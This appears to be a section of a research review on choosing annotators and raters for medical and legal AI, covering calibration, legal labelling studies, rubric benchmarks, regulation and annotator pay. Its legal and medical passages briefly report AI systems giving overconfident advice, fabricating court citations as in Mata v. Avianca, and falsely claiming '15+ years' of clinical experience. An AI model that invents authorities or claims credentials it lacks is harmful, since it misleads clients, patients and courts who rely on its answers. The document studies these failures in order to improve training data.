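For a report that scores 0.3, stating 30% confidence earns −0.61 and stating 90% earns −1.64. The training adjusted only the stated confidence, so it did not reward the model for writing worse reports that were easier to judge. The average gap fell to 0.106, and report quality stayed about the same.

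A second version attached a confidence to each sentence. Before training, the model gave full confidence to 1,379 sentences, and the radiologist's report supported only 45% of them. After training, it gave full confidence to just 53, of which 64% had support. By this measure, fully confident errors fell from roughly 760 to about 19. But training also lowered the model's confidence in many correct sentences, so a report containing only its most confident sentences would leave out most of what a doctor needs to know.

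As in the other methods, the model was trained on an automatic score, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues also had three clinical raters judge every sentence in 50 reports. The calibration gap, measured against the raters' average ratings, was 0.537 for the untrained model and 0.099 for the trained one. The trained model's confidence still correlated only weakly with the raters' judgements (0.27). A model can be well calibrated on average by giving every report a middling score. A radiologist who used this model's confidence to decide which reports to check would probably still miss many of the poor ones.

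## Law: lawyers, law students and lay people as annotators

Crowdworkers can label some legal text almost as accurately as law students, at about a ninth of the cost. In *Calpric*, Qiu, Lie and Austin (2023) had ten crowdworkers and ten law students label 600 short excerpts from privacy policies. The annotators recorded whether an excerpt mentioned a type of data, such as location or health, and whether the company said it collected, shared or stored that data.

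| | Crowdworkers | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted (at least 8 of 10 agreed) | 81% | 83% |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | 98% | 99% |
| Cost per accepted label | $0.92 | $8.20 |

The reference standard was an older dataset that other law students had labelled, so the test measures how closely crowdworkers match law students. A privacy lawyer might read some of the excerpts differently.

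### Narrow questions and an agreement rule

In a separate test on three policies, crowdworkers' individual labels were right 55% of the time when they had to find the relevant text in the whole document, and 78% of the time when software had already picked out a short excerpt. One policy had a sentence promising not to track the user's location without opt-in consent. Some crowdworkers reading the whole document selected only the first half of that sentence and recorded that the company did not track location at all.

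Most of the remaining gap between 78% and 98% probably comes from the rule that at least eight of the ten annotators had to agree. If ten people each had a 78% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes were independent, at least eight would agree on the right answer 62% of the time and on the wrong answer about once in 6,000 questions. In practice, 2% of the accepted labels differed from the reference labels, so either the crowdworkers sometimes shared a misreading or some reference labels were wrong.

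The rule suited this project because the team had nearly 52,000 privacy policies to draw on and could discard excerpts. Some policies are hopelessly vague, saying, for example, that a company "may not collect" personal information. Applied to questions about evictions, the same rule would discard the questions that confused people most, and a model would learn nothing from them. Like any vote, it would also keep errors that nearly everyone believes, such as that a spoken agreement is never binding.

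Classifiers trained on the crowd's labels also performed well. Qiu and colleagues compared them with identical models trained on two older datasets, labelled mostly by law students. The crowd-trained models had an average F1 score of 0.89 at recognising which type of data an excerpt was about, against 0.76 for the others. For health data the scores were 0.89 and 0.43. But the crowd had supplied several times as many labels about health data, so the comparison shows the value of having more examples of rare topics, not that crowdworkers read policies better. The team used the supervised classifiers' uncertainty to choose which excerpts to label next, but did not report how well calibrated the classifiers were.

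Privacy law often requires that people understand what they are consenting to, so Qiu and colleagues argue that an ordinary reader's interpretation is worth predicting even where a lawyer's would differ. This supports using lay annotators, though less strongly for terms that a statute defines. California's privacy law, for instance, gives "sharing" a particular meaning that crowdworkers may not know.

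### Merger agreements

Lay readers can't be expected to understand a merger agreement. *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset built from 152 of these agreements, using 92 questions from an American Bar Association study. Many of the questions concern the "material adverse effect" clause, which sets out how much harm the target company must suffer before the buyer can withdraw. One question is whether the clause covers events that "would" reasonably be expected to cause such harm or events that "could", an easier standard for the buyer to meet.

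The annotators were law students who received 70 to 100 hours of training, including lectures from merger lawyers and several quizzes. They worked in teams of three and settled each label by consensus, consulting an experienced merger lawyer if they could not agree. An experienced merger lawyer then reviewed every label. The project took more than 10,000 hours, which the team values at over $5 million at merger lawyers' usual rates, although the annotators were volunteers.

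The reviewing lawyers reported agreeing with the students about 80% of the time. This figure is an estimate because the team did not keep the records needed to calculate it. If the lawyers were right whenever they disagreed, about one label in five would have been wrong without their review, even after the training and discussion.

The corrected labels seem to be very reliable. A merger lawyer from outside the project answered the material adverse effect questions for ten contracts and disagreed with only 3 of 440 labels. After discussing those three with the annotation team, the lawyer accepted the original answers. The discussion may have swayed the lawyer, but even if all three labels were wrong, the error rate would be below 1%.

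*MAUD* is good evidence that trained generalists miss things that specialists catch. It does not show how much those misses would harm a model, because the team did not train one on the students' uncorrected labels. No crowdworkers tried the questions either, so the difference from *Calpric* could come from the texts, the questions or the standard of checking. Still, a company that had seen only *Calpric*'s result on privacy policies would badly underestimate the cost of labelling merger agreements.

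### Statutes and judges' reasoning

Some legal questions are hard even for well-trained people to answer consistently. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) had four upper-year students from a highly selective US law school classify paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions. The paragraphs came from cases likely to involve interpreting a statute, for example to decide whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable under an import tariff.

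A paragraph counted as "formal" if the judge applied the law as a closed system of rules, and as "grand" if the judge also considered whether the result made sense in light of its social, political or economic effects. The third category was for paragraphs in which the judge did neither. Each week the students labelled paragraphs, measured their agreement and discussed their disagreements.

The students took weeks to become consistent. Agreement improved after the team introduced a decision chart that broke the choice into a series of smaller questions, but the students' alpha was still only 0.63. They could also mark a label as low confidence, and did so for 11% of the formal paragraphs but fewer than 2% of those in neither category. The group then discussed and voted on each low-confidence label. Ordinary preference pairs would not record such doubts.

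The study had no practising lawyers or lay people to compare with the students, so it does not show whether more expertise would have helped. The categories come from legal historians, and a judge might find them just as hard to apply. The study is more useful as a warning that annotators need time, because a company that hired law students for a single afternoon would have collected the inconsistent labels that this team threw away.

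The students' labels were consistent enough to train a classifier. On the simpler task of detecting whether a paragraph contained any statutory interpretation, a small model trained on those labels had an average F1 score of 0.82, while GPT-4, given only a written description, scored 0.46. The trained model had an advantage because the test labels came from the same four students, whose habits it had learned. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

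### Contract review, where senior lawyers agreed least

Experienced lawyers do not always agree with one another. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), senior lawyers, junior lawyers and outsourced legal reviewers checked ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand against a list of standards. The senior lawyers' majority view was the reference standard.

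| | Senior lawyers | Junior lawyers | Outsourced reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Identifying issues (F1) | reference | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Locating them in the contract (F1) | reference | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Minutes per contract | 43 | 56 | 201 |

The outsourced reviewers agreed with one another perfectly and matched the senior lawyers' judgements slightly more closely than the junior lawyers did. They also spent more than three times as long on each contract as the juniors, which may explain the closer match. The senior lawyers agreed with one another least, so ranking annotators by agreement alone would have put them last, even though their judgement was the standard for scoring everyone else.

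The agreement figures need some care. Cronbach's alpha depends on how closely reviewers' answers correlate and on how many reviewers there are. In its standard form, with *k* reviewers and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With an average correlation of 0.5, two reviewers would have an alpha of 0.67 and four would have 0.80, so the three groups' figures are comparable only if the groups were the same size. The gap between 0.72 and 0.77 is small in any case, and the outsourced reviewers' perfect 1.00 could mean that they conferred or applied the checklist very literally.

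Martin and colleagues suggest that the senior lawyers agreed less because experienced practitioners vary more in their approach. That is plausible, since a contract can meet a standard on one reasonable reading and fail it on another. This ambiguity also makes a majority vote an unreliable reference, because a junior lawyer who sided with a thoughtful minority would be marked wrong. The team works for Onit, which sells legal software, and mainly wanted to show that language models could do the same work cheaply.

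### Whether lay people prefer a lawyer's advice

In RLHF, raters judge legal advice, which is a broader job than labelling a clause. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK. GPT-4o and lawyers who specialised in traffic, planning and property law answered the same 18 questions, which were based on posts to a legal advice forum. Each participant saw nine answers from the lawyers and nine from GPT-4o, each to a different question.

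In the first two experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

| | Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on lawyers' advice. When people knew the source, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, 110 other participants guessed whether a lawyer or GPT-4o had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have identified the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

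The team did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the experiments cannot show that people preferred wrong answers. They do show that lay raters do not necessarily trust a specialist more. In one case, a council had told a homeowner to replace a planned metal fence with a plain timber one. GPT-4o advised complying and cited sections of two planning statutes. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Both answers sound as if the writer knows the law, but they would lead the homeowner to act differently.

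Length does not explain the preference for GPT-4o, because its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170. They were also harder to read by a standard measure, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They point out that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models' answers often sound overconfident. If this difference in tone is why participants trusted GPT-4o more, training on their ratings would discourage the caution a good lawyer shows. The experiments did not vary tone or complexity separately, so both explanations remain guesses.

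The preference for GPT-4o was fairly modest. If the differences between participants' two average ratings followed a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave GPT-4o the higher average. Choices between individual answers would be closer to even, but the preference is still consistent enough for a reward model to learn.

Nobody trained a model on these ratings. *Calpric*, *MAUD* and the Supreme Court study used labels rather than preferences, and *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* used a language model's preferences for its legal dataset. None of these projects compared an RLHF model trained on lawyers' preferences with one trained on other people's.

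### What lawyers' rubrics catch

Lawyers have been more involved in testing legal models than in training them by RLHF. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, contains 500 legal tasks and 600 finance tasks. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, each weighted from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights.

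Everyone who wrote the legal tasks had a law degree and wrote only on topics within their expertise. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. Finally, experts who had not written the tasks reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. This suggests that most of the listed criteria were sound, but reviewing criteria one at a time is a weak way to find missing ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar for Chinese law in *LEXRUBRIC*, at a cost of about $154,000. Some of their 649 questions come from real requests for legal help, and lawyers wrote the rest in the style of the judicial exam. The annotators were legal practitioners or doctoral students who had passed the national qualifying exam, and three worked on each question.

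The team then tested the rubrics on three language models of different sizes. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, or all three scored about the same, the team looked for faults in the rubric. Legal experts approved every change, and the team dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. This probably removed many vague criteria, but it could also have removed some sound questions on which the larger model gave worse advice.

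The most useful result for choosing annotators is the gap between the clarity and accuracy of the models' answers. All scores are percentages of the available points.

| Model | Overall | Clarity and structure | Legal accuracy | Ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 93 | 69 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 75 | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 92 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 86 | 38 | 35 |

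A rater who can judge only clarity and organisation would find little wrong with any of these models' answers. GPT-5.2 earned 86% of the points for clarity but only 38% for legal accuracy. The models differed most on the ethics and safety criteria, which come closest to measuring confident error because they cover overconfident and misleading advice. But those scores are based on only 500 of the 12,337 criteria.

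An answer can state the law correctly and still get a low score. In one example, a car owner owed money to a repairer and two other creditors, all of whom had a claim on the car. The model ranked the claims correctly but lost points for not citing the relevant articles of China's Civil Code. A lawyer would want the article numbers to check the answer, though a client might not care about them.

*PRBench* found a similar pattern in other countries' law. Models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical guidance, but worse on correctness and the diligence that professionals expect. They sometimes reached the right conclusion through incomplete reasoning. Neither team asked lay people to rate the same answers, so it is unknown how many of these faults lay people would have missed.

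Once lawyers have written the criteria, a language model can apply them about as consistently as lawyers can. In *PRBench*, two experts grading the same answers agreed at a kappa of 0.59, while OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.60. Chen and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.59 between their LLM judge and three legal experts. By contrast, the dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed with one another noticeably more than GPT-4 agreed with them. A rubric may explain the difference, since it lists what a specialist would look for, but the fields and models also differed.

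Published scores go out of date quickly. The best legal scores in *PRBench*, 0.50 overall and 0.37 on the hardest half of the tasks, are from November 2025. The *LEXRUBRIC* results also lack the newest models. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the ranking on Vals AI's *LegalBench* with 88.56%, but that benchmark consists mostly of tasks with a set answer, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model would advise a tenant.

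### Invented citations in court

Court filings contain the best-known confident errors in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer suing an airline for an injured client relied on precedents that did not exist. Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases for *Mata*, with ChatGPT as the source. The court rebuked the lawyer in its June 2023 decision.

A more recent British case is *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which the Upper Tribunal decided in November 2025. Charlotin's database lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones, and the case led to a referral to the lawyer's professional body. The use of AI is listed only as implied, so the case is a less certain example than *Mata*.

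Such cases have multiplied. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at an estimated 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 by 4 June 2026. Some of the increase must come from more people using AI and more judges checking for its mistakes. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

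Giving a model access to legal sources reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time even though they look up documents before answering.

An invented precedent is a clear example of confident error, since it gives party names, a court and a date with no sign of doubt. But these cases do not show that annotators caused the errors. A model can learn to invent citations before anyone rates its answers, because legal citations follow a rigid format that a model trained to predict the next word can fill in without a real case. The database records what went wrong in court but doesn't cover how developers trained the model or whom they hired to judge it.

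Annotators could still make invented citations more or less common. If raters never look up the cases an answer cites, they may prefer an answer with three invented precedents to an admission that none were found. Researchers could test this by counting the same model's invented citations before and after RLHF, with one training run using raters who look up every case and another using raters who do not.

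Legal training might matter less in that experiment than time and access to a case database. A careful crowdworker could discover that a case does not exist by searching for it. The lawyer in *Mata* was qualified to spot a false precedent but did not check. Misrepresented cases, like the four in *Munir*, are harder to catch because they turn up in the search, and the rater has to understand the judgment well enough to see that the court decided something else.

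## How expertise requirements are set and what specialists cost

A developer needs to know what the judgements are for before deciding who is qualified to judge a model's answers. Coyne distinguishes three purposes: extension, evidence and authority. A medical or legal qualification matters most when annotators supply evidence about facts, and may matter little otherwise.

### What the annotator is for

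In extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who have no time to review every answer themselves. Suppose a company's clinical staff have written a policy on when a chatbot should tell someone to call an ambulance. A good annotator applies the policy as the staff would, and the staff have no reason to defer to a judgement they disagree with. A careful lay rater who sticks to the policy could do this job better than a cardiologist who thinks the policy is wrong. But annotators used this way can't supply medical knowledge that the designers lack.

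When annotators supply evidence, designers have reason to listen even if they disagree. Coyne argues that developers should favour people with the relevant expertise on factual questions, such as whether a drug dose is right, and may exclude everyone else. Annotators can also give evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether patients would find a reply cold. As in a poll, these annotators need to be representative of the community but don't need a degree.

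Authority means that annotators help decide how the model should behave because of whom they represent, somewhat as legislators do. For example, they might decide whether a chatbot should give survival odds to a cancer patient who hasn't asked for them. Knowing the odds doesn't give oncologists a special right to decide this for everyone else.

The purpose also affects how a developer should check judgements and combine them:

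| Purpose | Who should judge | Suitable check | When annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Match with designers' own labels | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between annotators | A majority vote may be defensible |
| Evidence about community views | A representative group | High agreement not expected | Record how opinion divides |
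| Authority | A random or representative sample | High agreement not expected | Majority rule is a common default |

The question "Which answer is better?" mixes all of these. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing annotators for each. A hospital could have pharmacologists check the dose, patients judge whether the answer is clear, and a cross-section of the public decide how blunt it should be. This would also save money, because the hospital would no longer pay pharmacologists to judge the writing.

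### What counts as an expert

Developers can use Coyne's distinction to decide when expertise matters, but not how much is enough. To set that level, they often rely on licences and years of experience.

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models and LLM judges on 1,026 questions about medical images. Each question has two answers from a pool of 12 models. Three doctors chose the better answer on six measures, including accuracy, relevance and creativity. The score is how often the tested model makes the same choices.

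The three doctors were registered general practitioners with four to five years' clinical experience. The team required board certification and trained them with a written guideline. Ding and colleagues call them medical experts, but by the definition used here they were generalist annotators for much of the test, because the images covered 13 organ systems and included tissue under a microscope, which a pathologist would interpret. A reward model would lose points if its judgment matched a pathologist's rather than theirs.

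The team also checked the doctors' consistency on 84 of the cases they had been unsure about, and at least two of the three doctors agreed every time. But two of any three people must agree when there are only two possible answers, even if they answer at random. The doctors' unanimity on most of the six measures is better evidence that they were consistent, though they could still have shared a misunderstanding about pathology.

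In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a similar requirement for a test of answers to written medical questions. They recruited ten licensed physicians with at least five years' practice, from fields including internal medicine, surgery and traditional Chinese medicine. The 795 test cases covered 26 specialties, so if each physician had one specialty, at least 16 specialties had no specialist on the panel. Even if the physicians had come from the ten specialties with the most cases, more than a fifth of the cases would have been outside their fields.

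Matching each case to a doctor in the right field would fix this but would make recruitment much harder. Only about 1% of the cases concerned eye medicine, so an ophthalmologist would have had about ten to judge. The results of the experienced radiographer in Copenhagen suggest that years of practice don't necessarily make up for a mismatch.

### Entry tests, training and tie-breaks

Companies that supply annotators need to screen applicants quickly. Mercor, one of the largest, uses AI-powered video interviews, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). An interview can test whether a CV is plausible, but it is a less direct test of whether an applicant would notice that an answer had confused two drugs.

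A developer could test that by giving applicants answers with known errors. Suppose the test has 20 wrong answers and applicants must catch at least 16. Someone who normally catches 60% of such errors would pass about 5% of the time, and someone who catches 85% would pass about 83% of the time. The test would also need some correct answers, or an applicant could pass by rejecting everything. Specialists would have to write the test, but they could use it to screen hundreds of people.

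Training can give annotators some of the knowledge a task requires, but *MAUD*'s law students received 70 to 100 hours of it and lawyers still had to correct many of their labels.

Developers also need a rule for resolving disagreements. Ding and colleagues used a majority vote. In *ProMedical*, two physicians judged each case independently, and a third, senior physician decided the cases they disagreed on. Agreement was high (weighted kappa 0.88). A senior tie-breaker can uphold a correct minority opinion that a majority vote would discard. But the senior physician sees only the disputed cases, so an error that both of the others miss is not corrected.

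### Where ProMedical's physicians were used

Geng and colleagues used the ten physicians' case-by-case judgements in the test. For the training data, about 50,000 questions, they relied mainly on language models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each question, and GPT-4.1 judged which criteria each answer met. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500 examples, which the team used to guide the next round. By the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review, and GPT-4.1's judgements matched the experts' 93.2% of the time.

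Some of the professionals' corrections relied on common sense as much as medical knowledge. One user wrote "If you are a doctor, please answer" before asking about an aunt's liver cancer. The first rubric penalized disclosure that the answer came from an AI. The reviewing expert objected that this disclosure was a safety feature, and the team rewrote the rubric.

In another case, a couple who had lost a pregnancy asked about a screening result. One answer was warm and medically accurate but claimed "15+ years" of experience reviewing such reports. *ProMedical* ranks answers by safety violations first, so this answer lost the comparison because of the false claim. A lay rater told to look for such claims could also have caught it, since knowing that a chatbot has no clinical experience doesn't require medical training.

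Scoring safety separately also improved training. When Geng and colleagues combined everything into a single score, the trained model scored 81.5% on safety. With separate scores and a heavy penalty for violations, it scored 90.3%, while its score for basic medical quality barely changed. This fits Coyne's advice to split up the question, and the gain didn't require hiring better-qualified people. None of these comparisons varied the reviewers' qualifications, so the project doesn't show how much the physicians' expertise contributed.

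### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions annotation but sets no qualifications for annotators. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to follow suitable practices for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation" of the data used to train, validate and test them. The data must also be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose.

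A regulator could argue that brain-scan labels from lay raters fail that standard if radiologists were available. The developer could reply that a vote among many trained lay raters was the best it could afford. In its summary of the article, the Commission says the data must be free of errors. This is stricter than the article, but the summary isn't legally binding.

Article 10 also requires developers to consider their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". This requirement is close to Coyne's question about what annotators are for. A company that treated patients' preferences as evidence of correct doses would have a hard time defending that assumption.

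High-risk systems also need technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the minimum contents, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex includes "labelling procedures" where relevant. An inspector could therefore learn how a company labelled its data, but that clause doesn't expressly require the company to say who did the work or what training they had.

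These rules are binding law, but they don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including some used in the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission can limit the Act's application where the law on a type of product already has equivalent AI requirements.

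Much of the AI discussed here may fall outside Article 10. A tool that helps a judge interpret the law is more likely to count as high-risk than one that helps a tenant understand an eviction notice. General-purpose models, such as those behind the major chatbots, have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

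In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommended that companies describe their annotators' expertise, the instructions annotators received, and the method for settling disagreements. The guidance addresses annotators more directly than Article 10 does, but it has less legal force because FDA guidance doesn't bind companies.

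### Advertised pay

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The same report gives $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. AI Productivity, a less established source, lists up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist working through Mercor. The data company Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting from November 2025.

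These are top rates for particular jobs. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a better idea of the range. The job board calculated each platform's median advertised rate in early December 2026:

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 an hour | $180 an hour | 15 |
| Law | $20 an hour | $141 an hour | 11 |

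Pay differs between platforms partly because the jobs and countries differ. A nurse checking transcripts and a surgeon writing rubrics both count as medicine, and some platforms hire where wages are lower. But in a broader category covering law, medicine and finance, the highest median pay was 12.5 times the lowest even among jobs open to US residents.

*ProMedical* paid its physicians far less, at $4 for each judgement of about 30 minutes, or $8 an hour. Geng and colleagues describe this as well above the usual rate for text annotation. The team works for Xunfei Healthcare, a Chinese company, and pay in China may be lower than in the United States. Still, data labellers on a Mercor project for Meta earned $16 an hour even after a pay cut from $21, according to AI Productivity.

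### A budget for 10,000 preference pairs

The cost of labelling 10,000 pairs depends on the number of judgements per pair (*n*), the hours each one takes (*t*) and the hourly rate (*w*):

$$\text{cost} = 10{,}000 \times n \times t \times w$$

The table uses *ProMedical*'s 30 minutes, then shows the effect of a quicker check. The middle column assumes two people judge every pair and a third settles the 20% on which they disagree, for an average of 2.2 judgements per pair. All figures are rounded.

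| Annotator and hourly rate | One judgement, 30 minutes | Two judgements and tie-breaks, 30 minutes | One judgement, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProMedical* physicians, $8 | $40,000 | $88,000 | $7,000 |
| Data labellers on the Meta project, $16 | $80,000 | $176,000 | $13,000 |
| Medicine, lowest platform median, $37 | $185,000 | $407,000 | $31,000 |
| Medicine, highest platform median, $180 | $900,000 | $1,980,000 | $150,000 |
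| Dermatologist, $250 | $1,250,000 | $2,750,000 | $208,000 |
| Civil rights attorney, $400 | $2,000,000 | $4,400,000 | $333,000 |

A developer would pay more than these figures because they exclude the platform's fee, training and recruitment. They are also based on advertised hourly rates, sometimes the highest one. A large AI company could still afford any budget in the table, but a hospital or university might struggle with most of the 30-minute budgets.

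Cutting the time for each judgement from 30 minutes to five saves almost as much as replacing the $250 dermatologist with someone paid $37. But 30 minutes gave *ProMedical*'s physicians time to check both answers against a detailed rubric, and a reviewer with only five minutes would probably miss more.

Cheaper annotators can also cost more than they appear to, because a developer needs more of their judgements. On the drug questions in *MedHalu*, lay raters would choose the sound answer of a pair about 61% of the time, and raters with health degrees about 73%. If *p* is that share, the number of judgements needed to establish which answer a group prefers is roughly proportional to

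$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

This comes to 19.7 for lay raters and 3.7 for raters with a health degree, so about five lay judgements are worth one of theirs. If lay raters cost $16 an hour and everyone works at the same speed, raters with health degrees are equally good value at about $84 an hour. They are the cheaper choice at $37 but not at $180, unless their own field gives them a bigger advantage than a general health degree did in *MedHalu*.

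The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If most lay raters make the same error, extra judgements can't correct it. The calculation also doesn't cover easy material, where lay work can be good value. Crowdworkers, for example, labelled privacy policies at about a ninth of law students' cost.

### Supply and working conditions

Judging each of 10,000 pairs once would take 5,000 hours at 30 minutes per judgement. Ten specialists working five hours a week alongside their clinical jobs would need almost two years. A hundred could finish in ten weeks, but a narrow field may not have a hundred willing specialists.

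Demand for such people has grown quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now has annualized revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $550 million recently. According to PYMNTS, experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, where many earlier studies recruited their lay raters. Prolific's definition of an expert could be much broader than a specialist in the field being judged.

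Contractors with high hourly rates may still get little work. Slashdot reports that Mercor pays its workers over $1.5 million a day, and AI Productivity says the company has more than 30,000 active contractors, which works out at about $50 a day each. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports an average Mercor rate of $110 an hour, so $50 pays for less than half an hour. The figures come from different months and secondary sources, so the result is rough, but it suggests that the typical contractor gets only a few hours of work a week.

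Many data workers earn much less. A researcher at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, interviewed people across the industry. People in wealthy countries with a doctorate or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but tasks that paid this much were rare. Most interviewees did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally received A$6 a day or less.

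An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, describes the work from the workers' point of view. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), tells the story of Katya, a former journalist who moved into content marketing and found that AI had taken over much of that work. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked about her CV, and Mercor later offered her a job that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

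Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it several days later. She received her next offer on a Sunday evening and had 45 minutes to sign the contract before an online briefing. She worked until she had to sleep because she feared this job would disappear too.

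Her account suggests that rapid turnover is a problem for any task that annotators need time to learn. The law students who classified Supreme Court opinions took weeks to become consistent, and annotators who are replaced every few days would never have that long. However, she was writing general copy rather than medical or legal answers, and she didn't measure how good the data was.

Secrecy makes the quality of the work hard for outsiders to judge. Mercor's contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives. A hospital buying a model would therefore have to take the developer's word that "experts" had trained it, without knowing whether they were neuroradiologists or general practitioners.

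### xAI's bet on specialists

Elon Musk's company xAI made an unusually public choice between generalists and specialists. In September 2025 it employed about 1,500 people to label data and train its chatbot, Grok, after adding about 700 since February. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes the layoffs that followed.

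On a Thursday night, xAI asked the team to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by the following morning. More than 200 people completed them. On Friday night the company laid off at least 500, telling them by email that it no longer needed most "generalist AI tutor positions". It then promised on X to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine and finance. Its website listed tutor pay of $45 to $100 an hour, well below the top rates advertised for doctors and lawyers elsewhere.

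The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* presented the cuts as part of a wider shift in which AI systems were taking over the cheap annotation work that had helped to build them. From the start of 2026, xAI recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. On 3 June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had paused hiring for specialists.

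The reports don't compare Grok's accuracy or confident errors under the two teams, so the layoffs aren't proof that generalists' judgements had made Grok worse, nor is the pause proof that specialists' judgements hadn't improved it. xAI chose to invest in specialists and later stopped adding more, possibly because of cost or because it had enough of them.

Other companies still want generalists. In November 2026 the science journalist John Horgan received an email inviting him to join Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network. Horgan (2026) reports in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* that the network's members write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning.

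## Where specialist judgement falls short

In HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in May 2025, two physicians grading the same chatbot answer against the same written criterion disagreed more than a fifth of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the test has 5,000 realistic health conversations and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for grading a model's replies.

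OpenAI also released 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses them. Each judgement records whether one physician thought an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of pairs. The physicians' kappa was therefore a little under 0.4.

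### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the verdicts ("met" or "not met") into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the case | 81.8% |

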